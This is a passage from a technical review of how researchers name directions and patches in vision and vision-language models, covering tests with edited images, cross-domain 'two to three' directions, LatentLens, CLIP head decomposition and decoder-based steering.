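An atom may match "striped belly" only because it responds to the branches that striped birds tend to sit on. To test for this, the researchers used an image generator to change one property of a bird, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. In the everyday scenes, they removed one kind of object. They checked whether the matching atoms switched on or off as expected. The score adds the net rates for the two changes. If the "spotted"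 atoms switched on in a net 60% of pairs and the "plain" atoms switched off in a net 50%, the score would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, out of a maximum of 2.

Trained autoencoders scored much higher on this test than untrained ones, which scored close to zero. But the monosemanticity score hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activity. Korznikov and colleagues found the same problem with standard measures for language models, and testing with edited images is one way to avoid it.

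The researchers tried dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 atoms, and larger ones were not always better. For TopK autoencoders on the bird photographs, the match with human labels improved up to 2,048 atoms, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more atoms that happen to coincide with a label without depending on the property itself. This is a reason to test names by changing the image, as Fel and colleagues did for the depth cues. It does not prove that 32,000 atoms are too many for DINOv2's patches, which vary far more than whole pictures of birds.

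### "Three" in digits, fingers and dots

A direction's name can also fit one kind of picture and fail on another. The phrases "three fingers" and "the digit three" share a word, but a photograph of three raised fingers looks almost nothing like a handwritten 3. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested whether 46 vision networks use the same direction for both kinds of picture.

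They used four kinds of picture: handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and computer-generated spheres. Within each kind, they paired every image of two with a similar image of three and averaged the differences, as for the gender direction. The pairs are approximate, since no photograph of three fingers matches a photograph of two in every other respect.

They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and individual steps they had not used to compute it. Four kinds of picture give 12 ways to apply a direction from one kind to another. The table shows how many of these gave a similarity clearly above that of random pairs, and how large the similarity was.

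| Network | Similarity within one kind | Transfers above chance | Similarity in those transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.45–0.59 | 4 of 12 | 0.03–0.05 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47–0.61 | 6 of 12 | 0.08–0.12 |
| CLIP | 0.51–0.74 | 12 of 12 | 0.08–0.29 |
| SigLIP | 0.65–0.86 | 12 of 12 | 0.17–0.54 |

All four networks have a direction from two to three within each kind of picture. In the classifier, the four directions are practically separate. DINOv3 has a weak common direction for fingers, dots and spheres, which all involve counting objects, but not for handwritten digits. The directions in CLIP and SigLIP are more similar across kinds, possibly because these networks learned from text as well as images, and captions use the same word for different kinds of three. Even in CLIP, the directions are much less similar between kinds than within one kind.

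Sonthalia and colleagues ran the same test on nine other contrasts. Across all networks, the direction from dog to horse transferred above chance, for example between photographs and sketches, in 99% of cases, and the direction from young to old did so in 95%. The figure was 47% for two and three, and 18% for dry and wet. Dogs and horses keep their shapes in a sketch, and faces and hands both wrinkle with age, but a wet road and a wet dog have less in common.

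The experiment used one embedding for each whole image, so the results may differ for patches. It shows that a direction's name can be too broad even if the direction passes every test on one kind of picture. For example, "from two to three" is too broad a name for the direction that DINOv3 uses on handwritten digits, and "from the digit 2 to the digit 3" is accurate.

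## Reading image patches as words in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures by passing patch embeddings to a language model alongside the embeddings of text tokens. Both kinds of vector are in the same space, so we can find the word nearest to each patch. In a comparison of 15 such models, the average share of patches with a fitting word nearby was 24%, 32% or 68%, depending on which word vectors the researchers searched.

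### How patches enter a language model

These models have three parts. A vision encoder, such as CLIP or DINOv2, turns the image into patch embeddings $v_i$. A small network called the projection converts each one into a vector $p_i$ with as many numbers as the language model's own token embeddings. The language model then receives the converted patches followed by the embeddings $e_j$ of the text:

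$$p_i = \text{proj}(v_i), \qquad x = [p_1, \dots, p_n,\ e_1, \dots, e_m]$$

In the simplest version, developers keep the encoder and the language model fixed and train only the projection, using images with captions. The language model predicts the caption one token at a time, and training adjusts the projection to make the correct tokens more probable. The projection only has to produce vectors from which the language model can write "dog", so the vector for a patch of a dog doesn't have to be close to the vector for the word "dog".

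In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained nine models this way, pairing each of three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) with each of three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also studied six published vision-language models with up to 72 billion parameters.

### One search, three lists of words

To name a patch, Krojer and colleagues describe a search in three steps:

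1. Compute a score between the patch's vector and every vector on a list of candidates.
2. Take the $k$ candidates with the highest scores. In their study $k$ was 5.
3. Return the descriptions attached to those candidates.

Two existing methods and their new one, LatentLens, all fit this scheme. They differ in the list and in the score.

| Method | Candidates | Score | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
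| Nearest input embedding | The language model's token table | Cosine similarity | A token |
| Logit lens | The rows of its output matrix | Dot product | A token |
| LatentLens | Embeddings of words inside phrases | Cosine similarity | A word and its phrase |

LatentLens builds its list by running about 3 million short photo descriptions through the language model and storing up to 20 embeddings of each token at each of eight layers. The embedding of a patch on a church tower might then match the stored embedding of "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", even if the two embeddings come from different layers.

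A made-up example shows how the list can change the verdict. Suppose a patch that shows a clock has the vector (1, 2).

| Candidate | Vector | Cosine similarity to the patch |
|---|---|---|
| "clocks" in the token table | (2, −1) | 0.00 |
| "ort" in the token table | (1, 1) | 0.95 |
| "clocks" in a phrase, after eight layers | (1, 3) | 0.99 |

A search of the token table returns "ort", which suggests that the patch has no meaning. Adding the phrase to the list makes the same vector a clear match for "clocks".

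With patches, as with text, the logit lens can return the next word instead of the current one. For an image containing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", which plausibly follows "couch" but doesn't describe the patch.

Averaged over the 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of patches were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the token table and 24% with the logit lens. Results differed widely between models. With the token table, 34 to 62% of patches were interpretable in models built on OLMo, but fewer than 20% in those built on Qwen2. The logit lens did poorly in early layers but reached 60 to 80% in late layers of the OLMo models, where embeddings are closer to the output.

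The share of patches interpretable with LatentLens varied less among the nine models with a fixed language model, mostly between 60 and 85%. But among the published models it ranged from 86% for the smaller Molmo model to 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The paper's abstract says that most patches are interpretable in every model studied, which isn't true of those two.

### Patches resemble words from the middle layers

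Because LatentLens stores word embeddings from several layers, it also shows which layer's embeddings a patch most resembles. Krojer and colleagues found that patches that had just entered the language model were closer to text embeddings from its middle layers than to its input embeddings. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the nearest neighbours of incoming patches came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, patches at every layer were closest to word embeddings from layer 16.

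Patches entering the language model may resemble words from a later layer because they have already gone through all the layers of the vision encoder. A token's input embedding carries no context, and the language model needs several layers to add it. In the models with a fixed language model, a text token's cosine similarity to its own input embedding often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while a patch's similarity to its own input often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, so these models changed the patches much less. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model, patches changed far more, but incoming patches still resembled words from a later layer.

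Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* They report that informative patch vectors match the middle layers' embeddings in length, and that feeding patches directly into those layers is sufficient. But in Krojer's nine models, patches were often 10 to 100 times as long as text embeddings, and they matched the middle layers only in cosine similarity, which compares direction and ignores length.

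The result also explains why the token table works poorly as a list of words to match patches against. The table holds words before the model has processed them, but patches already resemble processed words when they enter the model.

### What the 68% counts

For each model and layer, Krojer and colleagues drew 100 patches and had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, judge the five descriptions. GPT-5 saw the whole picture with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. A patch counted as interpretable if at least one description was related to the region in any of three ways:

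- A concrete match names something visible in the box.
- An abstract match names a related idea, such as an emotion or an activity. The instructions also allowed anything related to "the whole image context".
- A global match names something that is elsewhere in the picture.

The rule of one in five is generous. If each description fits with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fits is

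$$1 - (1-q)^5$$

If each of five descriptions independently had a 20% chance of fitting a patch, at least one would fit 67% of the time. A score of 68% therefore doesn't mean that the nearest word fits 68% of patches. The five descriptions of a patch are often similar rather than independent, so the true rate per description is probably higher than 20%.

About 65 to 75% of the matches were concrete. This appears to be a share of matches, not patches, so it doesn't show how many patches would pass if only concrete matches counted. The most frequent abstract matches were "foreground" and "background", which fit some region of almost any photograph. Global matches may be accurate readings of the vector, since DINOv2 has directions that mean "there is a rabbit elsewhere in this picture", but they are weak evidence that a patch works like a word for what it shows.

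The researchers checked GPT-5 against their own judgements on 1,020 items. The two agreed on 84.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement $p_e$ that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.844 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.68$$

A kappa of 0.68 usually counts as substantial agreement, though GPT-5 still differed from the human raters, who were the paper's authors, on about one item in six. The raters applied the same three categories as GPT-5, so the check shows that GPT-5 follows the rule fairly well but doesn't test whether the rule is too lenient.

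A shuffled control would measure the judge's leniency directly by giving each patch the five descriptions of a patch from another photograph and counting how often the judge still accepts one. Krojer and colleagues report no such control, though two of their other experiments are similar.

In the first, they tested a projection after only 100 of its 12,000 training steps, and 12% of patches were interpretable, which suggests a low rate of accidental matches. However, a barely trained projection may put every patch near the same few odd words. Shuffled descriptions would be plausible phrases about photographs, so they would fit by accident more often.

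In the second, they trained the projection to answer only whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture. Interpretability fell from 72% to 38%, and none of the original neighbours remained. The words that still passed were generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside", so a handful of vague words can produce a score of 38% under this rule.

The comparison between methods has a related weakness. All the LatentLens candidates come from descriptions of photographs, and the method joins word pieces, turning "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry". The other two methods search the whole vocabulary, which includes punctuation, fragments of code and words in other languages, so a random LatentLens candidate is more likely to fit a photograph. Restricting all three searches to the same words would show how much of the gap comes from the vectors. Some of it seems to, because the same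 output matrix works well in some models' late layers and badly in their early ones.

The names also depend on the training run. When the researchers retrained one projection from a different random start, the share of interpretable patches hardly changed, but on average only 2.5 of the five nearest tokens were the same. They describe the replacements as highly similar concepts. A patch thus seems to stay close to the same group of related words across runs, though which five are nearest is partly due to chance.

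### A nearby word and a direction for that word

Every vector has a nearest word, even a patch vector that is almost identical in every picture. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the patches entering a language model have such vectors. Two groups of them are closest to the tokens "igh" and "jav". Removing both groups from LLaVA-1.5 left its average score on a set of benchmarks practically unchanged, at 52.8 compared with 52.7 before. One group consists of the unusually long embeddings from CLIP. Darcet and colleagues had found that such embeddings in DINOv2 hold information about the whole image, but Fan and colleagues found little sign of this in the CLIP embeddings.

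A word that fits an image patch can be close to it in embedding space even if the patch's embedding doesn't encode the word's meaning. Suppose three perpendicular directions stand for "part of a photograph", "clock" and "tower". If a patch is (10, 0, 1) and the word "clocks" is (10, 1, 0), their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. The similarity comes entirely from the large "part of a photograph" component they share, and the patch's "clock" component is zero.

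Measured similarities are much lower. In one middle layer of two of Krojer's models, they clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4. At 0.4, the matched word's direction accounts for only 0.4², or 16%, of the patch vector's squared length. The word vector is also a mixture, since the embedding of "clocks" reflects the gold and the stone tower mentioned in the same phrase.

A direction for "clock" would also have to pass a steering test, but Krojer and colleagues acknowledge they did not test whether their descriptions affect the model's behaviour.

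Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran such a test with directions learned from text. They connected DINOv2 to Gemma 2 2B with a single matrix, trained once in the usual way and once with an extra loss term that penalized patch vectors a sparse autoencoder trained on text could not reconstruct. In each of 100 photographs, they then changed only the patch vectors covering one object. They subtracted the text atom for that object, such as "cat", or added the atom for another, such as "dog". A language model judged whether the description had changed accordingly.

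| Training of the projection | Object removed | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 12 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| With the extra term | 96 of 100 | 87 of 100 |

About half of the successful removals and a third of the successful replacements also introduced details that weren't in the picture. With the usual training, the text directions hardly worked. Patches can therefore lead a language model to write "cat" without using the "cat" direction that an autoencoder finds in text. The success after special training shows that developers can build shared directions into a model, but not that ordinary models have them.

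Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, take a similar approach with the logit lens. They note that maps of the lens's probability for "cat" at each patch are often poor in newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They add a training loss that raises this probability at patches inside a box drawn around the cat and lowers it everywhere else, which makes the maps much sharper. They attribute the poor original maps to image information leaking into the text positions. Krojer's results suggest another possible cause, which is that the patches contain the information but the output matrix has the wrong vectors for decoding it.

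### Text descriptions for CLIP's attention heads

An earlier method for finding names did not need a language model. CLIP matches images with captions, so it gives any text a vector in the same space as whole images. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used this shared space to name parts of CLIP's computation.

The final image embedding is a sum of contributions, one for each combination of patch, layer and attention head. The match between an image and a text is a dot product, so it splits into the same parts. If a head contributes a lot to the match with "a photo of five people", we can see which patches that contribution came from.

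Their algorithm describes a head using a large pool of text descriptions. It picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across many images, removes that direction from the output and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats. Together, the chosen descriptions cover most of what the head contributes.

Some lists have an obvious theme. One head's list included pictures with a pair of subjects, a trio of friends, five subjects and seven people, which suggests that the head responds to number. Another list, which combined Samoa, the letter K, a preschool teacher and "serendipitous discovery", has no obvious theme. Gandelsman and colleagues report that many heads, but not all, specialise in a property such as location or shape. They also used the decomposition to remove misleading features from CLIP.

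Here "number" labels a group of directions inside one head, while "five subjects" labels a single direction. The algorithm can only choose a direction's label from a list of texts that people supplied. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automated the labelling of heads by giving ChatGPT five hand-labelled heads as examples and asking it to name the property shared by the texts for each remaining head. By that paper's measure, the larger CLIP models had less entangled heads than the smaller ones.

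### The language model as a probe

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, let the vision-language model determine the directions. A model that can answer "What colour is the taxi?" must extract the colour from the patches in some way. Their method measures how the answer would respond to small changes in those patches.

The researchers fix a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and show the model a few images. For each one they calculate how a slight change in the average patch vector of the object changes the model's embedding near the output. As in the Jacobian lens for text, they average the results into one matrix $J$, which gives each word $t$ the score

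$$z_t = w_t \cdot J(\bar{v} - \bar{v}_0)$$

Here $w_t$ is the word's row in the output matrix, $\bar{v}$ is the average vector of the object's patches, and $\bar{v}_0$ is the average over the images used to estimate $J$. Rearranging the formula gives the word a direction, $J^\top w_t$, in the space of patch vectors.

Suppose a step of length 1 along the first coordinate of a patch raises the score for "yellow" by 0.5, and a step of length 1 along the second raises it by 2. The word's direction is then (0.5, 2), and a step of length 1 along it raises the score by 2.06. If the input embedding of "yellow" points along (1, 0), a step of length 1 in that direction raises the score by only 0.5. That embedding could still be the nearest word embedding to many yellow patches.

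This difference is clear in Qwen3-VL-4B. The table shows how often each method picks the right answer from four, and how often adding its direction makes the model give the intended new answer. The decoder method used 16 images for each answer, while an ordinary trained probe used 256 labelled images.

| Property | Reading, nearest word | Reading, decoder | Steering, nearest word | Steering, trained probe | Steering, decoder |
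|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 52% | 73% | 7% | 57% | 84% |
| Material | 65% | 79% | 15% | 51% | 82% |
| Shape | 41% | 66% | 15% | 43% | 86% |
| Activity | 53% | 85% | 4% | 44% | 80% |
| Object name | 61% | 79% | 5% | 5% | 44% |

The nearest input embedding matches the right colour about half the time, but adding its direction almost never changes the colour the model reports. The decoder directions can be used both to identify the colour and to change the model's report. They also worked, though less often, for words that none of the estimation images illustrated. Steering towards new colours succeeded 25% of the time, compared with under 1% for the nearest-word directions.

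Some of the advantage comes from the method itself, which looks for the directions that change the answer most efficiently. The vector added in these tests was also large, as long as the object's average patch vector. The researchers therefore asked the steering question in different words from those used to find the direction, and then in Chinese, and steering still worked. At an equal success rate of 40% on yes-or-no attributes, the decoder directions accidentally changed the object's name in 5% of cases, compared with 17% for the trained probe's directions.

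They also tried removing a property from an ordinary picture. The model's original answer was that a taxi was moving because it looked blurred. After they subtracted the "blurry" direction from the taxi's patches, the model's answer was that the taxi had stopped. This is a single example, but it tests whether the model normally relies on the direction.

The names still have limits. When the question was about the object's name, the method answered "orange" for 20% of orange-coloured things that weren't oranges, compared with 4% for the model itself. "Maroon" has no token of its own, so the method used the piece "mar", and steering towards it never worked. The model recognized laughing people with 95% accuracy, while no linear method exceeded 66%, possibly because averaging the patches obscured the few that showed a face.

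These directions are graded rather than on-or-off. de Senneville and colleagues made a series of 11 images that changed gradually from yellow through orange to red. Along the yellow and red directions, the embeddings moved gradually in a straight line. The patch vectors in this series showed no sign that training with a language model had forced colours into separate groups to match separate words. Mixtures of two countries inside a language model, by contrast, ended up on one side or the other in later layers, but the colour test looked only at patches as they entered the language model.

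### Patches from an encoder trained without text

DINOv2 learned from images alone, so we can use it to test whether patches are nameable only after training with captions. In Krojer's comparison, its patches were about as interpretable as those of CLIP and SigLIP. When paired with Llama 3, DINOv2 had a LatentLens score of 77%, and SigLIP had 62%.

The words come from the projection, which did train on captions. But a projection that is a single matrix $P$ can only recombine what the encoder provides. The dot product of a word vector $e$ with a projected patch is

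$$e \cdot (Pv) = (P^\top e) \cdot v$$

so it measures the component of the original patch embedding $v$ along one fixed direction, up to the direction's length. Kravets and colleagues used a matrix of this kind with DINOv2. They took the most active text atoms whose labels named an object in the picture and checked whether the patch that activated them most lay inside the box around that object. It did in 93% of cases for DINOv2 and 20% for CLIP. I-JEPA, another encoder trained without text, reached 70%.

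These figures come from models trained with the extra term and paired with Gemma 2 2B. CLIP did better with larger language models, but DINOv2 still led in every combination that Kravets and colleagues tested. They suggest that CLIP's training does little to preserve local details because it compares whole pictures with whole captions. So a patch can have a nameable direction even if the vision model wasn't trained with text, and CLIP's kind of text training may make the name less likely to describe that patch.

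DINOv2's patches lack some information that words could name. On pictures of written words, LatentLens returned the exact words from CLIP's patches but generic answers such as "screenshot" from DINOv2's. Krojer's models also wrote worse captions with DINOv2, averaging 4.4 out of 10 compared with 6.8 for the other two encoders, even though a similar share of its patches counted as interpretable.
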